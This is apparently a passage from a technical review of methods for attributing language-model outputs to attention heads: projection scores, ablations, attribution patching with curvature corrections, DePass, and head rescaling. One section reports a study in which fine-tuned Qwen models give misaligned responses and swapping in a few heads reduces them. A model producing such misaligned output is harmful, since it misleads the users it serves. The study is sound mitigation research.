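In GPT-2 XL, removing the top ten heads led to 0.97 logits of compensation: 0.51 from *B*, 0.32 from *R* and about 0.14 from normalisation. The normalisation share is small compared with the figure from Rushing and Nanda, as expected for a logit difference between two names.

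Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They removed enough heads in each to predict a loss of roughly 0.8 logits and tested them on 2,000 new prompts. They also repeated the ablation while holding some of the compensating heads at their original outputs:

| Model | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
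|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing heads with a large joint score slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". In the three largest, 54% to 68% of the predicted loss of preference reached the output. Holding both sets of compensating heads fixed brought the loss close to the prediction in the 410M, 1B and 6.9B models, which is good evidence that those heads caused the gap. In the 2.8B model, however, the loss became twice the prediction, so the components still free to respond must have increased it.

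The trend is partly explained by the small models suppressing the answer more before any ablation. In the 410M model, copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the preference for the right name, a quarter of its total size. In the 12B model they subtract 0.2, so a reduction in their suppression can restore less of the preference. The net response of other attention heads is also much weaker in the larger models.

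For this task, the projection score predicts the effect of removing a head better in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, another model family. But they had only one training run per size, the task is narrow, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, so I wouldn't extrapolate far.

### Scoring heads that find an answer in a long document

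The scores in these experiments come from short prompts with one obvious pair of answers. Gema and colleagues run a harder test by searching for heads that retrieve answers from long documents without copying them. Suppose one sentence in the document places Yuki next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in France. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki". Methods that use only attention can't distinguish this head from one that attends to the same words and writes something irrelevant.

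Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), starts from the split by source token described earlier. If $\phi_j$ is the part of the head's score on the correct token that comes from position *j*, the relevant passage has *n* tokens and the whole context has *N*, then at each step where the model generates a correct answer token they compute

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{passage}}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{passage}}\phi_j.$$

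The fraction scales the rest of the document down to the length of the passage. A head's LOCOS score is the average over all such steps in the trials that the model answered well enough.

LOCOS ranks heads by how much more the passage contributes than an average stretch of text of the same length. This contrast does not predict what removing a head would do. In an illustrative example from the paper, a passage of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the second figure is 0.23, so the contrast is about 4.5. The head's ordinary projection score is 63, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from outside the passage.

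The ablation differs from a gain of zero as well. Gema and colleagues replace a head's query with its average query, so that the head no longer chooses where to look according to the text. It attends roughly evenly and still writes a vector. They then ask the model questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark of such indirect retrieval, and measure ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the right answer, divided by the answer's length. These are the results on 800 new trials after ablating 50 heads in Qwen3-8B:

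| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Token matching, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Token matching, scored on literal retrieval | 0.292 |
| Same contrast with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Token matching, the main earlier method, credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the passage and is also the token the model generates. Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402 at every number of heads tested. The fourth row separates the effects of two differences between LOCOS and token matching. LOCOS compares the passage with the rest of the document, which accounts for a good part of the improvement, and projects onto the answer, which accounts for the rest.

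Gema and colleagues ran the test on six models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B and close to zero in the other five. Recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic stayed near their original levels, so the ablation doesn't impair every ability. On Qwen3-8B, it also cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. LOCOS heads were the most damaging choice in six of the twelve model-benchmark pairs.

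The result could be circular, because LOCOS picks heads that push towards the right answer, so removing them would naturally hurt it. To address this, Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer mainly from outside the passage. That made no more difference than ablating random heads.

A head that reads the passage and pushes against the answer also gets a negative contrast score, and nobody would expect removing it to hurt performance. The control may contain both kinds of head. A stricter control would use heads with high ordinary projection scores whose contribution comes mostly from irrelevant text. Still, the results for factual recall and arithmetic make it less likely that LOCOS merely finds heads that matter for every task.

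### Is later attention linear in a head's output?

Gema and colleagues list three reasons why a head's projection can differ from its real contribution: the final normalisation rescales it, later attention heads amplify or cancel it, and later MLPs transform it. They claim that the first two effects are linear in the head's output, so a learned linear map could correct for them but not for the effect of the MLPs.

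The linear approximation fails for normalisation when a head's output changes by more than a little, as the scale formula shows. For later attention, it holds only if the attention weights stay fixed. But an earlier head's output also enters the later head's queries and keys, which determine those weights through a softmax.

Suppose a later head adds 10 to the logit of "Yuki" if it attends entirely to the relevant passage and 0 if it attends entirely elsewhere. An earlier head with gain *g* writes something into its query that favours the passage by 2*g* before the softmax. The weight on the passage is then $1/(1+e^{-2g})$, which gives:

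| Gain of the earlier head | Later head's contribution | Straight line through the slope at a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.19 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.71 |
| 1 | 8.81 | 8.81 |
| 2 | 9.82 | 10.91 |

Removing the earlier head causes a drop of 3.81, while doubling its output causes a gain of only 1.01, because the later head already attends mostly to the passage. A linear approximation has a single slope, so it can't fit both changes. If the earlier head writes at both the query and key positions, its output can enter both the later head's query and its key. Scaling that output by *g* then gives their product a *g*² term, which stays the same when the output's sign is flipped.

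The tuned lens, the correction that Gema and colleagues tried, works on one position at a time, so it can't capture information that a head writes at one position and a later head carries to another. The ablation disturbs such routes because it replaces the head's query at every token position, whereas the LOCOS score counts only what the head writes where the answer appears.

On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only contrast beat LOCOS. Ablating the 20 heads it selected lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the 20 that LOCOS selected. If LOCOS did worse because it ignores later layers, the tuned lens should have helped. The tuned lens closed much of the gap when many heads were ablated and identified two heads in layer 11 that plain LOCOS had missed, but the first few heads it selected did less damage than those selected by plain LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that for this model,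 where a head attends under the contrast is more informative than either projection.

They also compared LOCOS with patching one head at a time, which allows for nonlinear responses. They removed or scrambled the relevant passage, copied in a single head's output from the intact run, and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to that of the strongest wrong answer. Only two of the top ten heads by this measure were also in the LOCOS top ten for Qwen3-8B, and only three for Gemma-3-12B. The top heads from both methods were mostly in late layers, so the two rankings overlap much more by region than by individual head.

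In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also picked several heads in the very first layer that patching did not. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations but can't decide between them. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, as happens to L0H2 in GELU-4L. Or several heads may do the same job, so that restoring one alone makes little difference. They therefore claim only that the selected heads matter as a group. The ablations support that, but a group of 50 can be essential even if many of its heads do nothing for the task.

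### Patching heads against a behavioural direction

Patching can also measure a head's effect on a direction inside the model instead of on a logit. In the study of emergent misalignment described earlier, Haseeb and Tahir copied single head outputs from a misaligned model into the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured the shift in cosine at layer 23, which includes any erasure or self-repair up to that point but not anything that happens in the 12 layers after it.

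The rankings of all 368 heads were moderately similar across the three misaligned models, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.60. To check the top five heads, Haseeb and Tahir copied all five in at once on ten new prompts and compared the result with five random heads from the same layers:

| Model trained on | Full shift in cosine | Shift from the top five heads | Shift from five random heads |
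|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.0761 | 0.0164 | 0.0029 |
| Financial advice | 0.0867 | 0.0420 | 0.0047 |
| Extreme sports | 0.0731 | 0.0380 | 0.0022 |

Ablating the selected heads had 6 to 17 times as much effect as ablating the random ones, but these ratios are imprecise because there was only one random set per model.

A shift in cosine needn't change what the model writes, so they also ran the swap in the other direction. While each misaligned model generated text, they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those of the original model. A separate language model judged 16 responses to each of nine prompts:

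| Model trained on | Misaligned responses | After replacing the selected heads | After replacing random heads (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads outperformed all ten random sets in every model, and the responses were no less coherent. The advantage over the random average was 10.6 percentage points for the medical model (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2) and much larger for the other two. The selected heads also explained a smaller share of the cosine shift in the medical model than in the other two, so the internal measure is at least consistent with the behaviour.

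Nine prompts is a small sample, and each kind of misaligned model came from a single training run. The replacement also removes more than what training changed in the five heads. The replacement outputs were computed from the original model's stream, so swapping them in also blocks any change from earlier layers that would have passed through those heads. Haseeb and Tahir don't compare their ranking with one based on plain projections, so it's unclear whether the extra runs for patching found heads that projections alone would miss.

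## Gradient and curvature measurements across the whole network

The projection score leaves out how later layers respond to a head. A gradient includes that response, at least for small changes. A backward pass computes the gradient by working through the network from output to input, finding how sensitive the output is to every internal activation. One pass covers every head and takes about twice as much compute as running the model.

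### The slope for one head

Give each head *h* its own gain $g_h$, and let *F* be the model's output (a logit, say, or the difference between two) after all later layers have responded. Raising the gain from 1 to 1 + ε adds ε times the head output $o_h$. If $\nabla_h F$ is the gradient of *F* at that head's output, then

$$\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_h}\right|_{g=1} = o_h\cdot\nabla_h F.$$

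If the gain applies at every token position, the slope is the sum of these dot products over positions.

The projection score is also a head output dotted with a direction, but the direction is different. At the last position, a head output reaches the final stream directly and also changes what each later component *c* writes there. If $J_c$ is the matrix of derivatives of that component's output with respect to $o_h$, the gradient is

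$$\nabla_h F = \nabla L + \sum_c J_c^{\top}\,\nabla L, \qquad \nabla L = \frac{t-(t\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r}{S},$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient through the final normalisation, derived earlier. Drop the sum over later components, then drop the part of ∇*L* that lies along the stream, and only *t*/*S* remains. So the projection score is the special case of the slope in which a fixed direction replaces the gradient.

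A head's projection score and its slope can differ completely. In the earlier Yuki example, if the head that steers a later head's attention writes nothing along the direction for "Yuki", its projection score is 0, but its slope is 2.1. At earlier positions in the text, a head has no direct path to the prediction, so its slope comes entirely from later heads that carry its output forward.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, made early use of this slope to decide which heads to prune. They multiplied each head output by a mask variable, normally 1, and differentiated the model's loss ℓ with respect to it:

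$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,o_h\cdot\nabla_h \ell\,\bigr|.$$

The average runs over examples, and Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because without it, positive and negative slopes from different examples cancel. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so $I_h$ measures how much a head matters but not whether strengthening it would help. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first, they pruned 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT, an early language model, without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply when they pruned more.

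### Attribution patching

The slope also gives a quick estimate of what happens when a head output changes from $o_h$ to some other vector $b_h$, such as its value on another prompt:

$$\text{estimate}_h = (b_h-o_h)\cdot\nabla_h F.$$

This is attribution patching. With $b_h = 0$ it predicts that removing the head lowers the output by exactly the slope.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method, which approximates every possible patch between two prompts using two ordinary runs and one backward pass. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position separately would take 120,000 runs, so Nanda estimates that the method reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000. It is meant for finding candidates, which the researcher then checks with real patching. According to Nanda, the approximation is decent for small activations such as head outputs and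 bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where the median error was 4% for head outputs and 45% for the residual stream.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a small change to its query barely changes its attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping in the query from another prompt could move the attention elsewhere. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after it.

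The other cause is cancellation, which matters more for head outputs. Suppose a head's direct effect is 2 and its effect through later layers is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the estimated total is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. A head whose large effects cancel in the full gradient will usually get a large estimate in some of these passes.

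### Curvature

As the Yuki example showed, a single slope can't fit both removing a head and doubling it. Second derivatives can allow for the difference. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the change in the gain of head *h*, and let $H_{hk}$ be the second derivative of *F* with respect to the gains of heads *h* and *k*. Then

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_h \varepsilon_h\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_h} + \frac12\sum_h \varepsilon_h^2\,H_{hh} + \sum_{h<k}\varepsilon_h\varepsilon_k\,H_{hk}.$$

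The diagonal terms, $H_{hh}$, bend the response to a single head. For the Yuki curve, $10/(1+e^{-2g})$, the slope at a gain of 1 is 2.10 and the second derivative is −3.20:

| New gain of the earlier head | Exact change | Slope only | Slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −7.62 | −4.20 | −10.60 |
| 0 | −3.81 | −2.10 | −3.70 |
| 2 | +1.01 | +2.10 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +1.17 | +4.20 | −2.20 |

Adding a curvature term to the linear prediction eliminates almost all of the error for removing the head and halves the error for doubling its output. For larger changes, the correction overshoots. Tripling the head's output raises the logit, but the corrected prediction is that the logit falls, because a parabola turns down where the true curve levels off.

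### Interactions between heads

The off-diagonal terms, $H_{hk}$, are interactions. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply together two numbers computed from the stream. Suppose one head supplies the first number and another head supplies the second (ignoring the nonlinear function that gated MLPs apply to one of them). Each head also adds 1 to the answer directly, so with gains $g_1$ and $g_2$ the output is

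$$F = g_1 + g_2 + 2g_1g_2.$$

With both gains at 1, the output is 4 and each slope is 3.

| Change | Exact effect | Sum of the separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first head | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Remove both | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Double both | +8 | +6 | +2 |
| Remove the first, double the second | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Here the diagonal terms are zero, so the slope perfectly predicts the effect of changing either head alone. It still fails to predict the effect of changing both, as would exact ablation of one head at a time. The projection scores are 1 for each head, so they predict a loss of only 2 when both are removed.

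Removing the second head lowers the slope for the first from 3 to 1. This is why *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), a method for pruning heads, recomputes its gradient scores after every removal. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) keeps the importance score of Michel and colleagues but adds a quadratic term to its bound on how much the loss can rise when several heads are masked.

Two heads can also do the same job. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to an attention score can nearly vanish when several attended words carry the same content, because attention taken from one word moves to another with that content. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two mentions of "Mary" and one irrelevant word, and raises the logit of "Mary" by 10 times its total attention on the two mentions. Two earlier heads each raise the attention score of one mention by 4. Removing either earlier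 head lowers the logit by 0.09, because most of the lost attention moves to the other mention. Removing both lowers it by 3.24. Adding the two gradient estimates gives a predicted drop of 0.36, and including all the second-order terms raises the prediction only to about 1.07.

Michel and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of redundancy is common. When they reduced one layer of BERT at a time to its single best head, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the 12 layers. The 12 changes add up to a loss of about 3.3 percentage points, yet the researchers concluded that cutting every layer to one head would do substantial damage unless the model was retrained. They also found that pruning heads by slope worked better than pruning them by the measured effect of removing each one, which would be surprising if the separate effects added up.

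Measuring interactions takes more computation than measuring slopes, but it is feasible. Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all the interactions among *n* components takes on the order of *n*² second-derivative calculations, and they don't attempt it. For gains, *n* calculations are enough, because differentiating one head's slope with respect to all the gains gives that head's interactions with every other head in a single backward pass. Llama-3.1-8B would need 1,024 of these passes per prompt, about as many as ablating each head once.

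### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors of attribution patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. If a patch changes a head output by δ, the error is

$$\text{exact effect} - \nabla F\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where *H* is now the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the entries of the head output. Building this matrix would be expensive, but the formula only needs its product with δ. To get that, they compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result once more. Adding the quadratic term to the estimate costs about three times as much as plain attribution patching.

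The same term gives a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\lvert\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\rvert}{2\,\lvert\nabla F\cdot\delta\rvert}.$$

A score near 0 means curvature barely affects the estimate, and a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate.

The tests covered 14 combinations of model and task. In the names task, the model completes sentences about people such as Mary and John, and the patch comes from a prompt with the names swapped. In the other two tasks, completing years and recalling facts, the patch comes from a prompt with one token replaced at random. The output is the log-probability of the right token. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error when the patch is split into five smaller steps and the correction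 is applied at each.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | With curvature | Curvature in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
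| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the names task in Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removes 82% of the error. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single correction more than doubles the error because the patch is so large that the parabola overshoots, as it does in the Yuki table.

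The correction reduces the error on facts only slightly, and curvature may not be the cause of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the old head output to the new one and should give the exact effect with enough steps. With ten steps, the error on facts was still 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, so extra steps didn't help. Either the output changes very abruptly along these paths, or the gradient methods and the patching experiment measure slightly different things.

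Most heads are much closer to linear than the table suggests. Over all heads and prompts in the general tests, attribution patching had a median error between 4% and 7% in four models. The large errors occur in the heads with large effects, which researchers care about most. Even so, attribution patching often selects roughly the right heads. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, it recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

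Attribution patching can underestimate an important head, such as L4H11, which GPT-2 uses to detect repeated names. The head's true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Adding the quadratic (curvature) term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which recovers well under half of the missing effect. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly marks the attribution patching estimate as untrustworthy.

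The reliability score catches most components with large errors, but it also flags many without them. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error was above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. These false positives are acceptable if flagged components are only given more computation. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, correcting only the components flagged at a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, using 28% of the computation.

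To save computation, Zhang and Wang describe changing all components together and reading each one's correction off the combined product. This correction includes a head's own curvature and its interactions with all the others. In the gated example, the slope alone correctly predicts a loss of 3 from removing one head, and the correction would lower that prediction to 2. The two corrected losses would then add up to 4, the true loss from removing both heads. The shortcut therefore divides the effect of a joint change among the components, but the table compares estimates with patches made one at a time. This mismatch may cause some of the remaining error.

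The opposite choice, adjusting the gradient to suit joint changes, has a similar drawback. Edin and colleagues' method does this, and it was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 combinations where Zhang and Wang tested it.

Another option is to measure a few components' effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct later ones. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 test. They also found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign on other prompts of the same task, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. For attention heads in two Qwen models, they measured some exact effects on calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its estimate on new prompts. This cut the error in average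 effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect selection bias, because they chose which heads to measure by the size of their estimated effects and so didn't sample all prompts evenly.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the main source of error is the response of the later network, not the nonlinearity at the patched component. Their evidence comes from MLP neurons. Let *z* be a neuron's input, *f*(*z*) its output, and *M* the model's output as a function of *f*(*z*). By the chain rule,

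$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'\,f''(z) + M''\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the neuron's own function, and the second from everything after the neuron. Across three models, the measured curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature $f''(z)$, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using $f''(z)$ to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

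These numbers show that $f''(z)$ alone is useless as a correction, but not that the later network causes most of the error. The local term in the chain rule is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $M'$, and $M'$ varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Leaving out $M'$ could greatly weaken the correlation even if the rest of the network were linear.

In Pythia-2.8B, however, their results suggest that most of the error for neurons comes from the neurons' own nonlinearity. Pythia models have no gating, so patching a neuron's input has exactly the same true effect as patching its output to match. Yet the median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs.

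An attention head's output is added directly to the residual stream, so any curvature in the response to that output must come from later layers or the final normalisation.

### Does removing LayerNorm help?

Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to improve in their version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, where the projection score had become exact for direct effects. They compared attribution patching with real patching at every layer on 480 prompts from the names task. The total error was no smaller than in the control model that kept LayerNorm. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They concluded that other nonlinearities probably limit the method.

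A simpler explanation is that attribution patching had less to gain from removing LayerNorm, because a true gradient already includes the first-order effect of normalisation. A score with a frozen scale omits this effect. For the earlier head with a score of 0.5 for "Italy", using the gradient reduces the error in the direct effect from 0.29 to 0.08, and for "Italy" minus "Spain" from 0.05 to 0.02. Removing LayerNorm would eliminate only the remaining error.

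This explanation works for small changes, but Baroni and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, which can be a large change. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0), and normalisation divides the stream by its length. Replacing the stream with (5, 0) raises the readout from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4. The gradient estimate is 0.64, while holding the scale fixed gives exactly 0.4 because both streams have length 5. For patches this large, normalisation can cause serious errors in attribution patching, and removing it should help.

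The first-order explanation therefore can't account for the result by itself. Attention and the MLPs probably cause most of the error for whole-stream patches, as Baroni and colleagues suggest, though fine-tuning may also have made them less linear. The experiment also doesn't show what happens for single heads, whose outputs are much smaller. Running the same comparison on head outputs would test the first-order explanation more fairly.

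### Exact decomposition with DePass

The opposite strategy is to freeze every nonlinear step. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the stream at some layer into components, such as one vector for each head output and one for everything else, and carry each component separately through the rest of the network:

1. At each normalisation, they divide every component by the scale from the original run.
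2. At each attention head, they keep the original attention weights. The head then acts linearly, so it can process each component on its own.
3. At each MLP, they keep every neuron's original activation and divide its output among the components.
4. At the end, they take the dot product of each component with the unembedding vector of the answer.

The components add up exactly to the original stream at every layer, and their final scores add up to the logit. Unlike an ordinary projection score, a head's score now includes what later heads copy from it and its share of later MLP outputs.

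An exact sum doesn't make the parts predictions, because there are many ways to divide the same total. The MLP step makes this plain. Hong and colleagues measure how strongly each component feeds into a neuron, then turn these inputs into shares with a softmax. Suppose a neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs 0 for negative ones, and that four components feed it 3, 1, 0 and −1. Its output is 3:

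| Input from the component | Share of the output under DePass | Actual fall in output if the component is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.49 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.05 | −1 |

The shares add up to 3, as they should. But softmax shares are always positive, so the component that suppresses the neuron and the one that has no effect on it both get a little credit for activating it.

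Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic and compare it with two others. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat factual questions and masked the 10% of input tokens that each rule ranked highest. The probability of the right answer changed by 81% with the softmax rule, 65% with a rule that shifts and rescales the inputs, and 59% with one that divides the output in proportion to them. All three rules preserve the exact sum, so exactness can't explain why one works better than another.

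Freezing attention also leaves out the effect a head has by redirecting attention. In the Yuki example, DePass gives the earlier head no credit for this effect, but removing that head lowers the logit by 3.81.

DePass can still rank heads well. Hong and colleagues removed heads from Llama-2-7B-chat on the names task and on factual questions. Accuracy fell more when they removed the heads ranked highest by DePass than when they removed those ranked highest by a gradient score like the one in attribution patching. When they removed the lowest-ranked heads instead, accuracy fell less with DePass's ranking. They removed many heads at once, and a gradient measured with every other head in place can mislead in that case. The tests compare only the order of the heads, so they don't check whether a DePass score of 2 logits predicts a drop of 2 logits.

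## Experiments that rescale or edit the selected heads

Many researchers rank heads because they want to change how a model behaves. After picking the top heads, they can multiply each head's whole output by a gain or change only the part that lies along the task direction. The projection score predicts the same effect for both interventions, although they change the residual stream differently.

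### Two ways to turn a head up or down

Let *d* be the task direction, scaled to length 1. A head output *o* splits into a component along *d* and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$o = p\,d + o_\perp, \qquad p = o\cdot d.$$

Multiplying the whole output by *g* multiplies both parts. To change only the component along *d*, one edits the head's output matrix *W*:

$$W' = \bigl(I + (g-1)\,dd^{\top}\bigr)W,$$

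where *I* is the identity matrix. The head then writes $g\,p\,d + o_\perp$. A gain of 0 removes the component and a gain of −1 reverses it. The direction must have length 1 for this to work. With the unscaled direction for "Italy" minus "Spain", (3, 4, 0), a gain of 0 would multiply the component by −24.

Both interventions multiply the projection by *g*, so the frozen-scale prediction is the same. Their effects on the squared length of the stream *r* are different:

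$$\lVert r\rVert^2 + 2(g-1)\,r\cdot o + (g-1)^2\lVert o\rVert^2 \qquad\text{(whole output)},$$

$$\lVert r\rVert^2 + 2(g-1)\,p\,(r\cdot d) + (g-1)^2p^2 \qquad\text{(component only)}.$$

Head A from the earlier example writes (2, 1, 2), and its component along the scaled direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is 2. If the whole stream is (3, 4, 12) and the normalisation scale is its length, 13, the readout along *d* is 5/13, or about 0.38.

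| Gain | Stream length, whole output rescaled | Stream length, component rescaled | Change in readout, whole output | Change in readout, component | Predicted by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 12.4 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| −1 | 8.3 | 12.0 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 13.9 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 24.2 | 17.7 | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.62 |

At every gain, the score predicts the effect of editing only a head's component along *d* better than the effect of rescaling the whole head, because the component edit changes the stream's length less. At a gain of 5, rescaling the whole head produces only a quarter of the predicted increase. This difference in accuracy would shrink if the stream pointed mostly along *d*, since the component edit would then change the stream's length a lot too.

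Rescaling a head's whole output changes both its component along *d* and the remainder, which is the part orthogonal to *d*. The remainder accounts for five-ninths of the squared length in head A, and usually for much more in a model with thousands of dimensions. Any later head or MLP that reads the remainder will respond to the change. A component edit changes the output only along *d*, so later layers can respond directly only to that change.

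### Inverting and amplifying whole heads

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, rescaled whole heads that seem to specialise in a concept, such as country names or colours. They chose the heads as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and average each head's output over the tokens of each prompt.
2. Take the unembedding vectors of a list of words that belong to the concept.
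3. Find the word vector with the largest total dot product with the head's outputs, ignoring signs.
4. Fit the outputs as closely as possible with the vectors chosen so far, subtract the fit, and repeat on what is left, typically for 50 rounds.
5. Rank the heads by the share of the variance in their outputs that the fit explains.

The first round is close to a projection score, but the final ranking doesn't account for the length of the output and, like the recognition score of Yang and colleagues, has no sign. It also averages over the prompt rather than focusing on the last token, where a head has its direct effect on the answer.

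The main intervention was inversion, which multiplies a head's output by a gain of −1. This moves the stream by twice the head's output, a large change. In the second-order formula from the previous section, the curvature term is four times as large for inverting a head as for removing it. Basile and colleagues amplified heads with a gain of 5, for which the term is 16 times as large as for removal.

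One experiment on Mistral-7B selected heads that generate country names and tested the effect of inverting them on TriviaQA, a general knowledge question set. Just over 6% of the answers in the test set are countries. Inverting the top 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on those questions. Performance on the other questions declined more gradually as more heads were inverted. Inverting random heads made no significant difference.

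Their random control is stricter than most. They drew ten sets of unselected heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. But they didn't match the sets by output norm, and inverting a head with a larger output norm moves the residual stream further.

Basile and colleagues also ranked heads by the average logit each gives to country names. Inverting these heads hurt performance too, but equally on questions with and without a country as the answer. They conclude that this simpler ranking finds heads that matter for answering questions but aren't specific to countries.

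The average logit is a projection score, because averaging a head's dot products with many word vectors gives its dot product with their average. But it doesn't contrast those words with others, so it has the same weakness as the single-token scores described earlier. The TriviaQA result is therefore good evidence against scoring without a contrast, but it doesn't show that projection scores in general select unspecific heads.

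The simpler ranking did better at reducing toxic text. Basile and colleagues used prompts designed to draw offensive responses from Mistral-7B and had another model list the offensive words in those responses. They then inverted the heads associated with these words. The table shows the number of toxic responses on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, as a multiple of the original number:

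| Prompts | Heads inverted | Head Pursuit | Average logit | Random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Engineered prompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Engineered prompts | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
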